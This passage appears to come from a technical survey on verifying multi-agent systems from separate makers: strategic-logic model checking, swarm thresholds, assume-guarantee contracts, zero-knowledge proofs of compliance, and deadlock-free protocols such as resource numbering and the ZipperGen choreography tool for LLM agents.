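Memoryless strategies make the problem decidable, but it can still take a lot of computation. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that running time is usually estimated from the number of states, while engineers write compact descriptions, in which thirty yes-or-no variables can produce over a billion states. If agents see everything, checking ATL takes time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the length of the description. For memoryless strategies with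 imperfect information, they correct an earlier, lower estimate by proving that the problem for compact descriptions is among the hardest in a class called P^NEXP, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of the description.

They also treat a stricter reading of the formulas, in which the strategy must work from every state that a team member considers possible. This is probably the right reading for a car that can't see round a corner, because the car needs a plan that works whether or not something is there. On this reading, even questions about a single step are as hard as the full problem.

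### Tools and the sizes they handle

*MCMAS*, by Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, presents an open-source symbolic checker of the same name. The checker handles CTL, ATL and formulas about what agents know, and returns counterexamples. PRISM-games extends PRISM to games with chance and can check whether a team can ensure an outcome with at least a given probability. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) cites both tools, along with the newer VITAMIN and STV. STV shrinks a model before checking it.

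Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, report run times for a checker of ATL*, which extends ATL by allowing longer combinations of temporal operators after the team is named. They first tested it on a system of agents that drive a counter up to a maximum within a limited number of steps. The version of the checker that lists every state took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic version handled over 3 million in less than an hour and a half. Both ran on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

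Those runs end after a fixed number of steps. Checking unlimited runs takes much longer, as a second test shows. In this test, several processes compete for one resource, and the formula ⟨⟨Pᵢ⟩⟩G(waitᵢ → F ¬waitᵢ) means that process i can ensure that it never waits forever. With six processes the model has only 257 states, but ATL*AS took 21 seconds, and MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS for a more expressive logic, took almost 17 hours. A process may also stop waiting by giving up, so a positive result does not show that every process gets the resource.

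The formula can also limit what can be checked. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli could check formulas that required a sequence of up to 18 milestones, but with 19, every program they used to translate the formula ran out of resources.

They also modelled a more realistic case, in which two defenders with a shared budget protect five servers from one attacker. The checker handled versions with over a million states in under an hour. It also found the smallest budget that guarantees a defence over ten steps, which was between 10 and 14 units depending on the rule the defenders used to judge what looked suspicious. In the full problem, the defenders see only part of the system, which would make it undecidable. They avoided this by assuming that the defenders see everything and restricting which actions the defenders may take.

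Model checking can probably handle a few million states for questions about strategies, and far more for regular systems with simpler properties. Either capacity is enough to check a junction or a locking protocol, but is hardly enough for a city.

### Any number of copies

All these checks apply to a fixed number of agents. Parameterised verification instead takes a template that describes one agent and checks whether a property holds for every number of copies. Apt and Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide this for all systems. Some classes of systems, however, have a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size settles whether the property holds for every size.

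Some properties hold only once a group is big enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, look for an emergence threshold, a number t such that the property holds for every swarm of t or more robots. Smaller swarms may behave in any way. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the few robots that the formula mentions, and replace all the others with a set that records which local states at least one of them occupies. The set ignores how many robots are in each state, so this abstract model is finite.
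2. Follow its runs, and cut off each one when it has repeated a cycle more often than the formula could detect.
3. For each remaining run, count how many robots it would take to produce it, and let t be the largest such number plus the robots kept in step 1.
4. Check one ordinary swarm of exactly t robots.

Adding robots to a swarm that already has at least t changes nothing that the formula can express. The property therefore holds for all swarms of at least t robots or fails for all of them, and the single check in step 4 shows which.

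Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the Beta algorithm, which is supposed to gather robots into a cluster. In their simplified version, when a robot loses contact with another, it turns round if too few of its neighbours can still see the lost robot. If it has gained neighbours, it makes a random quarter turn, and otherwise it drives straight on. The arena is a 5 by 5 grid that wraps round at the edges, and robots can communicate with those in adjacent cells. The property is that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to all the others forever, where "knows" means that this is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the robot.

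The procedure gave a threshold of 16, and the property fails for 16 robots. It therefore fails for every larger swarm, which no number of simulations could have shown. The paper gives no run time and leaves implementing the procedure to future work. The final check is also large, since the positions of 16 robots on 25 cells alone allow about 2 × 10²² combinations. The first rule applies when the number of neighbours is less than a parameter β, and the example sets β to zero. Read literally, this means the robots never turn back for a lost companion, so the failure may reveal little about the algorithm as people would normally use it.

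In 2019, Kouvaros and colleagues proved that verifying open systems, which agents can join and leave, is undecidable in general, but they also found a decidable class. In this class, an agent responds to which actions others perform, regardless of who performs them or how many do. They add two local states to the agent template, "not yet joined" and "gone", and treat joining and leaving as ordinary actions. The open system then behaves like a closed one with enough copies of the agent, so existing methods apply. For robots that have to stop in a target zone on a short track, their tool built a model with 1.49 million states in 30 seconds and confirmed all three properties they checked.

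Sharing a resource falls outside this class, because it depends on exactly one agent getting the resource. For such systems the tool has only a partial procedure, which may end without an answer. It did produce an answer for a model of trains that share a tunnel, which had 45 states and took 0.0023 seconds to build. The check confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, but it also found that the signal can stay red forever if a train leaves the system while in the tunnel. Other groups of agents could get stuck in the same way if a member can be switched off while it holds something the others need.

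Both papers assume agents with a hand-written policy. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) allows a neural network for perception, while ordinary code limits which actions the agent can take based on what it perceives. The formulas can cover only a fixed number of steps, because the problem is undecidable without this limit.

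The example is a colony that needs guarding. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and regains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A small network, trained with four agents, uses an agent's health to decide whether that agent volunteers to guard. The first question was whether at least two agents can still be alive after k steps. This takes a colony of two for k = 2 and a colony of three for k = 3, 4 and 5, because two agents can't take turns guarding for that long without one of them reaching zero. The slowest check needed for these answers took 133 seconds. Direct checks of six agents over four or five steps, which the method makes unnecessary, reached the one-hour time limit.

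The second question was whether the agents always survive. They don't, because a volunteer is still free to rest, and the whole colony dies if nobody guards in the first step. One of these checks took 37 minutes, and others ran out of time.

The network in this example has one input and eight hidden neurons. The network in a Cybercab processes images from eight cameras, and these run times give no reason to think the method could verify a network close to that size.

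### Assuming that agents pursue their goals

ATL covers everything the outsiders could do, which is usually too pessimistic because it includes actions they have no reason to take. Rational verification excludes those actions. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) defines it as checking which properties hold if the agents choose strategies that form an equilibrium. This is usually a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

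*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool for this. The user supplies a model of the possible actions, a goal for each agent as a temporal-logic formula, and a claim about the whole system. EVE checks whether the claim holds on some equilibrium run or on all of them. Gutierrez and colleagues report that the main problems take doubly exponential time in the worst case, even when the model lists every state. If the formulas belong to a restricted fragment that covers typical "every request gets a response" properties, some versions of these problems take only polynomial time.

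Verifying agents from their goals is attractive when they have separate makers, because a goal is much easier to disclose than a policy. A robotaxi company, for example, obviously wants its cars to reach their destinations, and it could publish that goal without revealing any code.

But small differences between goals can reverse the result. Two cars might meet nose to nose on a narrow street, each with the goal of getting through eventually. Both waiting forever is not an equilibrium, because either car could reverse out, let the other pass and then drive through. Rational verification would therefore rule out the standoff. If each car's goal is instead to get through without ever reversing, neither can gain by backing up, so waiting forever is an equilibrium and the standoff is possible. An outsider would find it about as hard to learn how much a maker minds reversing as to learn the policy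 itself.

Even perfect knowledge of the agents' goals wouldn't be enough to predict their behavior, because agents don't always pursue their goals well. All five agents in the left-first ring want to work, but they freeze. In 11111, any of them could do better, under most timings, by putting its resource back and trying again later. The frozen run is therefore not an equilibrium, so rational verification would leave it out even though these agents produce it. The three Waymos in San Francisco presumably had compatible goals too.

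*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) argues that verification needs to model agents as rational because real systems combine ordinary code with autonomous robots and human users. That is a good reason to use rational verification when designing rules. For example, a city could check whether its right-of-way rules give any maker an incentive to build cars that refuse to back up. But an equilibrium is weak evidence that a particular group of cars won't get stuck, because the faults to worry about are mostly cases where a policy fails to serve its goal.

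### How well this fits independent makers

Agents from different makers can be checked together even if they are written in different programming languages. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, built a checker that does this directly from the agents' source code. To keep the number of states down, it examines the system only after an agent has completed a full cycle of reasoning. On a simple one-agent program, this and related shortcuts reduced the states visited from 11,080 to 11, and the time from seven minutes to four seconds. The user must make sure that the property being checked doesn't depend on anything that happens mid-cycle. Their multi-agent examples had two or three agents.

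The makers don't have to show their code to one another either. They could give it to a regulator or a testing company that runs the check and publishes only the result. The check would have to be repeated whenever any maker updates its software, since a proof covers only the policies that were checked.

Most parameterised results assume copies of a single template, but the 2015 and 2019 papers both note that their methods extend to a finite number of templates. Three robotaxi companies, each with any number of cars, would need three templates, or more if a fleet runs several software versions at once. Producing the templates is the main obstacle, because a modern driving policy is far too big to write down as a list of local states and actions.

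The verifier therefore has to work with a simplified model. If it allows everything the real agent can do and some things it can't, a proof that no run contains a collision or a deadlock also covers the real agent, but the checker may report counterexamples that the real agent would never produce. A verifier can even represent a large language model this way, as a component that may choose any permitted action. If the simplified model leaves out something the real agent does, the proof doesn't cover runs with that behavior, and the checker gives no warning because those runs aren't in the model. Only someone with access to the agent, usually its maker, can establish that the simplified model allows everything the agent can do.

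## Contracts that stand in for a private policy

If every maker publishes an assume-guarantee contract for its agent, a verifier can try to prove the collective property from the contracts alone. The RSS rules for cars and the flight plans of drones are contracts of this kind already in use.

### What a contract contains

Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, define a contract as a pair. The assumption is a set of inputs, meaning the things that the agent's surroundings may do to it. The guarantee is a set of input-output pairs, meaning the acceptable responses to each input. They then define how contracts relate to agents and to one another:

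- Satisfaction: an agent satisfies a contract if, for every input in the assumption, every output it can produce is acceptable under the guarantee. On all other inputs it may do anything.
- Refinement: a contract refines another if it assumes no more and, on the inputs that the other contract covers, guarantees at least as much. Any agent that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original.
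- Composition: agents that satisfy their own contracts together satisfy the composed contract. In a chain where agent 1's output is agent 2's input, the composed assumption contains the inputs that agent 1 accepts and for which agent 2 can accept every response that agent 1's contract permits.

In one of their examples, the input is a constant number between −1 and 1, and the output must be within 1 of it at the start, within 1/2 after one step, within 1/4 after two, and so on. A system that copies its input satisfies this contract, and so does one that starts at 0 and covers half the remaining distance at each step. Nobody can tell from reading the contract which one the maker built.

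Now suppose that agent 1 has assumption A₁ and guarantee G₁, and agent 2 has A₂ and G₂. The proof rule for showing that the pair has a property P has four premises:

1. Agent 1 satisfies its contract.
2. Agent 2 satisfies its contract.
3. G₂ implies A₁, and G₁ implies A₂, so each agent provides what the other relies on.
4. G₁ and G₂ together imply P.

Anyone can check from the published contracts whether they fit together and imply P. Only checking that an agent satisfies its contract requires access to an agent, and each such check involves just one. If agent 1 assumes nothing, the rule is sound because G₁ holds, so A₂ is true, and G₂ and then P follow. If both agents assume something, the argument is circular, and whether it is valid depends on what they promise.

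### A shared loading bay

Two delivery robots from different makers share a loading bay, and a barrier admits one robot at a time. Robot A may stay for 60 seconds and robot B for 20. Otherwise the makers publish the same promises:

1. My robot leaves the bay within 60 (or 20) seconds of entering it.
2. It never blocks the entrance while the other robot is inside.
3. If the other robot is waiting when mine leaves, mine stays out until the other has had its turn.
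4. If mine is waiting, the bay is free and promise 3 does not oblige it to stay out, it enters within 2 seconds unless the other gets in first.

Each maker has to assume that the other robot has kept its promises so far, because robot A, for example, can't leave on time if robot B is blocking the entrance.

Robot A waits longest when it arrives at a free bay and robot B enters first, almost 2 seconds later. Robot B leaves within 20 seconds and must then stay out, so robot A enters within another 2, for a total wait of at most 2 + 20 + 2 = 24 seconds. By the same argument, robot B waits at most 2 + 60 + 2 = 64 seconds. Neither result requires knowing how the robots plan their routes or why robot A is slower.

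Promise 3 matters most for fairness. Without it, robot A could starve as agent 2 did in the ring.

### When promises depend on each other

The makers' promises are circular, since each robot's good behaviour depends on the other's. The reasoning is still sound, by induction over time. We can divide time into short steps and read each contract as requiring its robot to keep its promises at every step, provided the other robot has kept its promises at all earlier steps. If a robot ever broke a promise, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both robots would have kept their promises until then, so both contracts would still apply, and breaking a promise at that step would violate a contract. Therefore, if both robots satisfy their contracts, neither ever breaks a promise.

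*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper on verifying computer networks, traces induction over time in such proofs to Misra and Chandy in 1981. It makes time an explicit variable in the promises, so the proof can avoid circular reasoning without a fixed order of the components.

The induction works because each promise covers one more step than the assumption it depends on. If each robot had to behave well only when the other did so at the same step, both could misbehave at once without violating either contract.

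In continuous time, there is no next step by which a guarantee can outlast its assumption. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of contract satisfaction. Weak satisfaction, where the guarantee lasts as long as the assumption, is enough if there are no cycles of influence between agents. If there are cycles, the paper requires uniform strong satisfaction, where the guarantee outlasts the assumption by some fixed amount of time. The amount has to be fixed because extensions of 1/2 second, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on would never extend the guarantee past the first second.

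Liveness promises can fail even in discrete time. Suppose two agents each hold a resource the other needs, and each maker promises, "My agent eventually releases its resource if yours eventually does." If neither agent ever releases its resource, both assumptions are false, so both agents satisfy their contracts but stay deadlocked. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) calls this simultaneous antecedent failure. The induction doesn't help because it relies on a first breach, and no finite trace can show that an agent has broken an "eventually" promise.

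A deadline does not necessarily help either. If each maker promises that "my agent releases its resource within ten seconds of yours doing so", that is a safety promise, but two agents that never release their resources also keep it. The deadlines in the loading bay work because each robot's clock starts when that robot enters, regardless of what the other does next.

The reasoning becomes valid if we also require that liveness promises not depend on one another in a circle. One way to ensure this is to rank the promises and allow each to depend only on those of lower rank, so that the lowest depend on no other promise. For example, if agent 1 promises to release its resource within ten seconds whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 promises to release its own within ten seconds of that, both resources are free within twenty seconds. *TaDA Live* (2019), a method for proving that concurrent programs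 terminate, has a similar rule. It assigns each obligation to a layer, and a program may wait for others to fulfil an obligation only if that obligation's layer is strictly below the layer of every obligation the program may itself be holding.

To meet this condition, one maker has to make the unconditional promise. If two cars can meet nose to nose on a narrow street, their makers have to agree which one backs up first, and each would presumably prefer that it be the other's car.

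Even without such conflicts, contracts that fit together are hard to write. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, automate this for networks of linear systems, including circular ones. They give each contract adjustable parameters and measure how far the assumptions and guarantees are from matching with a single number. Each subsystem solves a small optimisation problem that shows how to adjust the parameters, and this repeats until the number reaches zero. Separate makers could conceivably negotiate this way, exchanging adjustments instead of designs. But the method needs linear models, and few driving policies are close to linear.

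### Graded contracts

The contracts so far are either satisfied or violated, but many tasks can be done more or less well. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) therefore scores each trace between 0 and 1.

In the paper's example, vehicles 1 and 2 carry goods to a construction site and vehicle 3 provides a video feed. After each call from the site, vehicle 3 and at least one carrier must respond within two time steps. This shared requirement counts for half the total score, and each vehicle's own goals count for a sixth. A carrier scores 0 on its own goals if it stops getting regular two-step breaks at its base. Otherwise, it scores 1 if it never travels in bad weather and 1/2 if it does.

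If the calls and the bad weather never stop, a perfect total is impossible. The carriers can share the trips and score 1/2 each, or one can make every trip, give up its breaks and score 0 while the other scores 1. The total is 5/6 either way, but the carriers have to settle on the same arrangement. For each total, the contract lists the permitted ways to divide the score, along with ordinary promises about who responds to which calls. The group meets its specification if it always achieves the best total that the calls and weather allow. If the other vehicles' behaviour makes every permitted division impossible, a vehicle only has to do the best it can on its own goals.

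The rules also close a loophole, since no agent can escape its obligations by making its own assumption false.

Dewes and Dimitrova proved that any group whose agents satisfy such a contract meets the specification. They also proved the converse, that any group meeting its specification satisfies some such contract. The converse is of limited use for private policies, because the contract in its proof prescribes each agent's exact behaviour, and publishing that contract would reveal the policies.

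The experiments compared checking each agent against its contract with checking the whole system at once. They ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a 30-minute limit.

| System | Agents | Check from contracts | Check of whole system | Re-check after one agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 s | over 30 min | 10 s |
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 s | over 30 min | 24 s |
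| Shared tasks, larger version | 6 | 156 s | 289 s | 13 s |
| Shared tasks | 4 | 50 s | 34 s | 4 s |
| Helping robots | 5 | 15.7 s | 9.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Helping robots | 3 | 1.5 s | 1.3 s | 0.2 s |

Checking with contracts was faster for the three hardest systems and slower for the three easiest, where the many small checks took longer than a single large one. The number of agents didn't predict difficulty well, since both systems that exceeded the time limit had only three agents. Re-checks were between 5 and 44 times faster than the full contract checks, and this speedup may matter more in practice because makers update their software often. A failed contract check doesn't show that the system is faulty, since the contract may be inadequate.

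### Contracts for agents that learn

An agent that learns its policy by trial and error can rarely guarantee success, so Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, write probabilities into the contract. A contract covers one or more events, such as pressing a particular plate. For each event, it sets a time limit and the probability of success the agent must achieve from the worst permitted starting position. It also includes a rule for choosing the next event and an automaton that tracks whether each event may be needed later, is available now, or can no longer be needed. Contracts for different events combine easily because each requirement concerns a single event.

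The running example is a maze in which a rook, a king and a knight press plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. Each piece moves as in chess, with a 20 per cent chance of slipping. The training algorithm assigns events to the pieces, trains the pieces, measures their success and then checks whether to change the assignment. After 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded at the first plate on the upper route in 1 per cent of attempts and at the final move to the throne in 55 per cent. The algorithm switched to the lower route, and later gave the knight several events that the king had been failing at. After 2.75 million steps, the six events on that route had success rates of 98 to 100 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives the team about a 96 per cent chance of finishing.

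The teams succeeded in every final evaluation on three other cooperative tasks, with five training runs each. In a timing pilot, comparable methods took 7 to 11 times as long to train.

These results are not a guarantee, because the contract concerns the worst starting position, while the success rates are estimates from trial runs. Klukas and Neary say that the estimates are not certified lower bounds. The framework also assumes that only one event is in progress at a time and that idle agents never interfere. In the maze, pieces may share a cell, so they can't block each other in a corridor, which rules out the kind of jam that occurred in Austin. Still, contracts with success probabilities are probably a better fit than strict ones for learned policies, and for LLM agents, which seldom meet a contract exactly.

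### Inspection by a trusted third party

Everything above depends on each agent satisfying its contract, and a maker has an interest in claiming that its agent does. The simplest remedy is an inspector that all the makers trust, such as the regulator or testing company mentioned earlier.

The inspector can use model checking. Contracts make this easier because the inspector can check one agent at a time, and different makers can use different inspectors. Contracts don't change the limits on the size of agent that model checking can handle, so a large driving network is still too large to check.

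The main drawback is that makers have to disclose their designs to an inspector. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, expect tension between regulators who need to see a system and makers who want to protect their designs, especially if several organisations or countries are involved. The inspector also has to confirm that the program it examined is the one the vehicles run.

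### Testing and learning from outside

Conformance testing leaves the policy private and compares only the agent's responses with those the contract permits. If the tests are a fair sample of conditions in service, a tester who sees 152 successes in a row can be 99 per cent confident that the agent succeeds at least 97 per cent of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million attempts, the tester needs about 4.6 million successes in a row.

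Testing can prove that an agent meets its specification if the agent has finitely many states and the tester knows an upper limit on their number. But the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of extra states the agent might have beyond those in its specification. Without a known limit, no finite number of tests is enough. For example, an agent that puts the resource back a thousand times and then keeps it forever would pass any test with fewer than a thousand requests.

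Automata learning builds a model of an agent from its responses to inputs. It goes back to an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner sends sequences of inputs, constructs the smallest automaton consistent with the responses, and looks for a sequence on which the automaton and the agent differ. When it stops finding any, a model checker can examine the automaton. In 2015, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues learned a model of the software that manages a printer's engine status. The model had 3,410 states and 77 inputs, and learning it took about 60 million queries. They could be sure the model was right because they also built one directly from the source code, which a maker with a private policy withholds.

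Deliberately hidden faults are harder to find. With 77 inputs there are about 2.7 billion sequences of five, so 60 million queries would probably miss a fault that only one of them triggers. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) makes the same objection to testing chip designs by simulation, since a malicious supplier can hide logic that activates only under rare conditions. Automata learning also partly defeats the purpose of keeping the policy private, because an accurate automaton reproduces the agent's behaviour.

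### Proofs that reveal only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Berrang and colleagues use it to show that a secret system satisfies a public temporal-logic formula. Their method for systems with few states has four steps:

1. The maker publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes its model without revealing it.
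2. The maker publishes a ranking function, which gives a number to each combination of a system state and a state of an automaton that looks for violations. The number must never rise, and must fall whenever the automaton takes a step that would recur forever in a violation.
3. The maker and the verifier both list all conceivable starting states and steps that would break these rules, whether or not the secret system has them.
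4. The maker proves cryptographically that its committed model contains none of the items on the list.

The number can't fall forever, so no violation can occur. This is the usual liveness argument, applied to a system the verifier never sees.

The list grows with the square of the number of states. On a cloud machine with 32 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, the largest system this method handled had about 3,600 states and took roughly 35 minutes. A second method requires the system to consist of rules with linear conditions, and the computation it needs depends on the number of rules instead of the number of states. For a model of a computer requesting a network address, with about 2 million states, the proof took 25 minutes and the verification took 3 minutes.

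The test closest to resource sharing was to prove that a scheduler gives several processes turns without starving any of them. With four processes, the model had only about 315 states, but the second method took 68 minutes to produce the proof. With five, the second method ran out of memory, although the first finished in about 34 minutes.

Each maker could in principle prove its own contract using a formula of the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", and anybody could then combine the contracts. None of the benchmarks does this. The commitment also fixes only a model, so somebody still has to establish that the software in the vehicle behaves like the model. Secrecy is also incomplete, because the formula and the ranking function are public and may reveal a good deal about the system. Berrang and colleagues leave open the problem of choosing them so that they reveal little.

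Earlier protocols hid a proof about a public formula. Shen and colleagues point out that if the formula is secret too, a dishonest maker could substitute a harmless one, so the commitment is essential. They split the formula into a public specification and a secret design and check that the two fit together. Their method proves that a hidden circuit computes the same function as a public one, but it reveals the size of the proof and the number of gates. They demonstrated it on arithmetic circuits and on the S-Box, a component of the standard AES cipher. The S-Box has only 256 possible inputs, so a tester could try them all.

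Memory has been the main obstacle to larger cases. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) tested ZKUNSAT, the protocol that Shen and colleagues built on. They ran it on 510 proofs that certain logical formulas have no solution, and it certified 220 of them within a memory limit of 32 gigabytes. Storing every intermediate result used much of the memory. Grouping the steps into chains avoids this, but the lengths of the chains reveal something about the proof, so Karthikeyan and colleagues padded or split the chains to make them all the same length. With 16 steps per chain, their version certified about 62 per cent more proofs than the original. But the formulas came from a 2002 competition, and ordinary solvers now handle formulas with millions of variables.

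Related cryptography can protect a system's privacy while it runs. Henzinger and Karimi (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, describe protocols in which a monitor learns only whether the system satisfies its specification. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) uses secret sharing for the same purpose.

### When a maker updates its policy

Sharf and colleagues note that without contracts, even a tiny change to one component means restarting the verification from scratch. If an updated agent's contract stays the same, only that agent needs a new check. An inspector has to examine the new version, and a tester has to repeat the tests. For a zero-knowledge proof, the maker has to publish a new commitment and prove the property again.

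If the contract changes too, whether the other makers are affected depends on whether the new contract refines the old one. Suppose an update lets robot B leave the loading bay within 15 seconds instead of 20, under the same assumption. The new contract refines the old one, so robot A's maker doesn't have to do anything, and robot A's longest wait falls to 19 seconds. But if robot B can leave within 15 seconds only when robot A never stays longer than 30 seconds, the new contract is not a refinement, because it assumes more than the old one. Robot A, which may stay for 60 seconds, no longer meets robot B's assumption.

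Graded contracts can go out of date even when an agent's requirements become easier to satisfy. In Dewes and Dimitrova's example, suppose vehicle 1 gets an update and bad weather no longer lowers its score. A contract that sends vehicle 2 out in storms still fits both vehicles, but the group no longer gets the best possible score, because vehicle 1 could make those trips instead. The makers would have to renegotiate the contract, even though neither vehicle had violated it.

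## Protocols that rule out deadlock by design

To use a protocol, the makers first agree on shared rules about which messages and resource requests an agent may send, and when. They choose the rules so that no group of agents that follows them can deadlock. This differs from using contracts, where each maker writes its own promises and somebody then has to check whether those promises are compatible.

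### Numbering the resources

The classical rule is the numbering that freed the ring from deadlock: an agent may ask for a resource only if its number is higher than that of everything the agent already holds. The search of 70 states covered only one ring of five agents, but a short proof covers any number of agents and resources:

1. Suppose that some agents form a circular wait.
2. Every agent in the circle holds the resource that the agent before it wants, and is waiting for another one. Under the rule, the resource it is waiting for has the higher number.
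3. So the numbers of the wanted resources rise with every step round the circle. After a full circle we are back at the first resource, whose number would have to be higher than itself.

This is impossible, so no circular wait can form. The proof uses nothing about the agents except that they follow the rule, so it covers agents with private policies too, as long as something makes them follow it. A lock server can do this by recording what each agent holds and refusing any request for a lower-numbered resource. But the server has to meet some conditions that are easy to overlook:

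- All the resources need a single numbering. If one company numbers its files and another numbers its charging bays, an agent that holds a file may wait for a bay while the agent in the bay waits for the file, and neither server will notice anything wrong.
- Each agent needs a single identity. An agent with two accounts could hold resource 5 under one name and ask for resource 2 under the other.
- Agents have to return what they take, so the server still needs deadlines after which it takes resources back.

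The rule creates extra work because agents don't always know in advance what they will need. If an agent editing file 7 discovers that it also needs file 3, it has to release file 7, take file 3, take file 7 again and check whether anyone has changed it in the meantime.

On a narrow street, the rule amounts to a reservation system, which the street in Austin did not have. If we number the stretches of road from west to east, an eastbound car reaches them in ascending order. A westbound car reaches them in descending order, so it has to reserve the whole street, starting at the west end, before it drives in.

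The rule also covers only waits for resources. Suppose agent 1 holds resource 5 and waits for a message from agent 2, while agent 2 waits for resource 5 before it sends anything. The agents are deadlocked even though both followed the rule. Preventing this requires a protocol that also covers waits for messages.

### One description of the whole interaction

If two makers write their agents separately, each agent may wait for the other to send the first message. The global-to-local method avoids this by starting from one description of the whole interaction, such as "the buyer sends an order to the seller, then the seller sends a price to the buyer". A program then derives each participant's part from the description, which is called projection. The buyer's part is to send an order and then wait for a price, and the seller's part is to wait for an order and then send a price. Every wait has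 a matching message because both come from the same step in the description.

This method has two main versions. Multiparty session types treat the global description as a type, much like the types that stop a program from adding a number to a word. Each maker writes its own program, and a type checker compares it with the part projected for it. In 2017, Laura Bocchi and colleagues published a version in which monitors make this comparison while the programs run, which suits makers who don't want to show their code. In choreographic programming, the global description is the program, and a compiler generates each participant's code from it.

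Choices are the difficult part of both. Suppose the buyer may accept or refuse the price, and a shipper has to deliver the goods if the buyer accepts. The shipper doesn't take part in the decision, so it can't know whether to wait for a parcel unless somebody tells it the result. Session types usually deal with this by rejecting global descriptions in which a participant would have to behave differently in two branches without learning which one applies.

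### ZipperGen

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, take the choreographic route for LLM agents, and their language doesn't reject descriptions for this reason. They also provide an implementation in Python, called ZipperGen. Apart from the empty program, a global description can contain the following:

- Messages: msg A(x) → B(y) means that agent A sends the value x and agent B stores it as y.
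- Actions: act A: y = f(x) means that agent A computes something on its own. The function f may be an LLM call, a tool call or a decision by a person. The language fixes the types of its inputs and outputs and treats the rest as a black box.
- Sequences: one part of the description follows another.
- Branches: in "if c@B", agent B alone evaluates the condition c and picks a branch, although other agents may take part in what follows.
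- Loops: in "while c@B", agent B alone decides whether to go round again.

One named agent evaluates the condition of each branch or loop, because the agents share no memory. If two agents each evaluated the condition from their own data, they might get different answers and take different branches.

The other agents still need to learn what the owner decided. In one of the paper's examples, agent A keeps tossing a coin until it gets tails, and agent B has to perform one step for every head. Only A sees the coin, and the description contains no message from A to B, so B can't tell when to stop. Any correct implementation therefore has to add a message in every round. ZipperGen's projection adds these control messages automatically. The owner sends "true" or "false" to every other agent in the loop or branch, and those agents wait for it before they continue. Each control message carries a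 tag for its loop or branch, which keeps it separate from ordinary messages and from nested loops.

A second example shows that agents may need control messages even when they exchange many ordinary ones. A planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the planner sends it to a reviewer, who sends a critique to an orchestrator. Either way, the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and reports the result to the orchestrator. The executor may finish before the reviewer does. If the orchestrator processes whatever arrives first, it then takes the result before the critique, and the run can no longer be completed as described. The planner prevents this by sending the orchestrator a control message to wait for the critique first.

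Bollig and colleagues proved that, for every description whose messages have matching types, the derived programs are free of deadlock, meaning that every partial run can be continued until all agents finish. Sequences of two parts are the difficult case in the proof, because agents move from the first part to the second at different times. The "zipper lemma" shows that the agents still in the first part can always finish it in a way that fits what the others have already done in the second. The main theorem shows that, leaving aside the control messages, the completed runs of the derived programs are exactly those that the global description allows. Bollig and colleagues checked all of these results in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step by computer.

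The guarantee against deadlock does not rule out livelock. Every partial run can be continued until everyone finishes, but a run may still go on forever if the owner of a loop never decides to stop. The paper assumes that every loop ends. In its medical example, two LLMs exchange verdicts on a diagnosis until they agree, and only a counter in the loop condition prevents them from continuing forever.

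The guarantee also assumes that every action returns. An LLM call that hangs will stop its agent and every agent waiting for it, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The same problem arises if actions take locks internally, since two agents could each hold a file the other needs. The guarantee would not apply because the description doesn't include locks taken inside an action. Numbering the files would prevent this deadlock, so the two methods work well together.

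A deadlock-free workflow can still do the wrong thing. ZipperGen lets an LLM write the global description while the system is running. In a small experiment, six models each had ten attempts at writing a workflow that splits an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents, and could revise a rejected workflow up to seven times. Three of the models never produced an acceptable workflow. The other three produced 28 in total, all of which ran to the end, but only 22 gave the right answer. In the other six workflows, the model had misapplied an instruction about division by zero, so the agents coordinated correctly but computed −10 instead of 0. None of the six models was newer than GPT-4.1, so current models would probably do better, but the improvement would come from the models rather than from the guarantee against deadlock.

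This division between coordination and actions suits separate makers fairly well. Each maker can keep its prompts, models and tools private because they are part of the actions. But it has to run the derived program around those actions, and all the makers have to accept the same global description.

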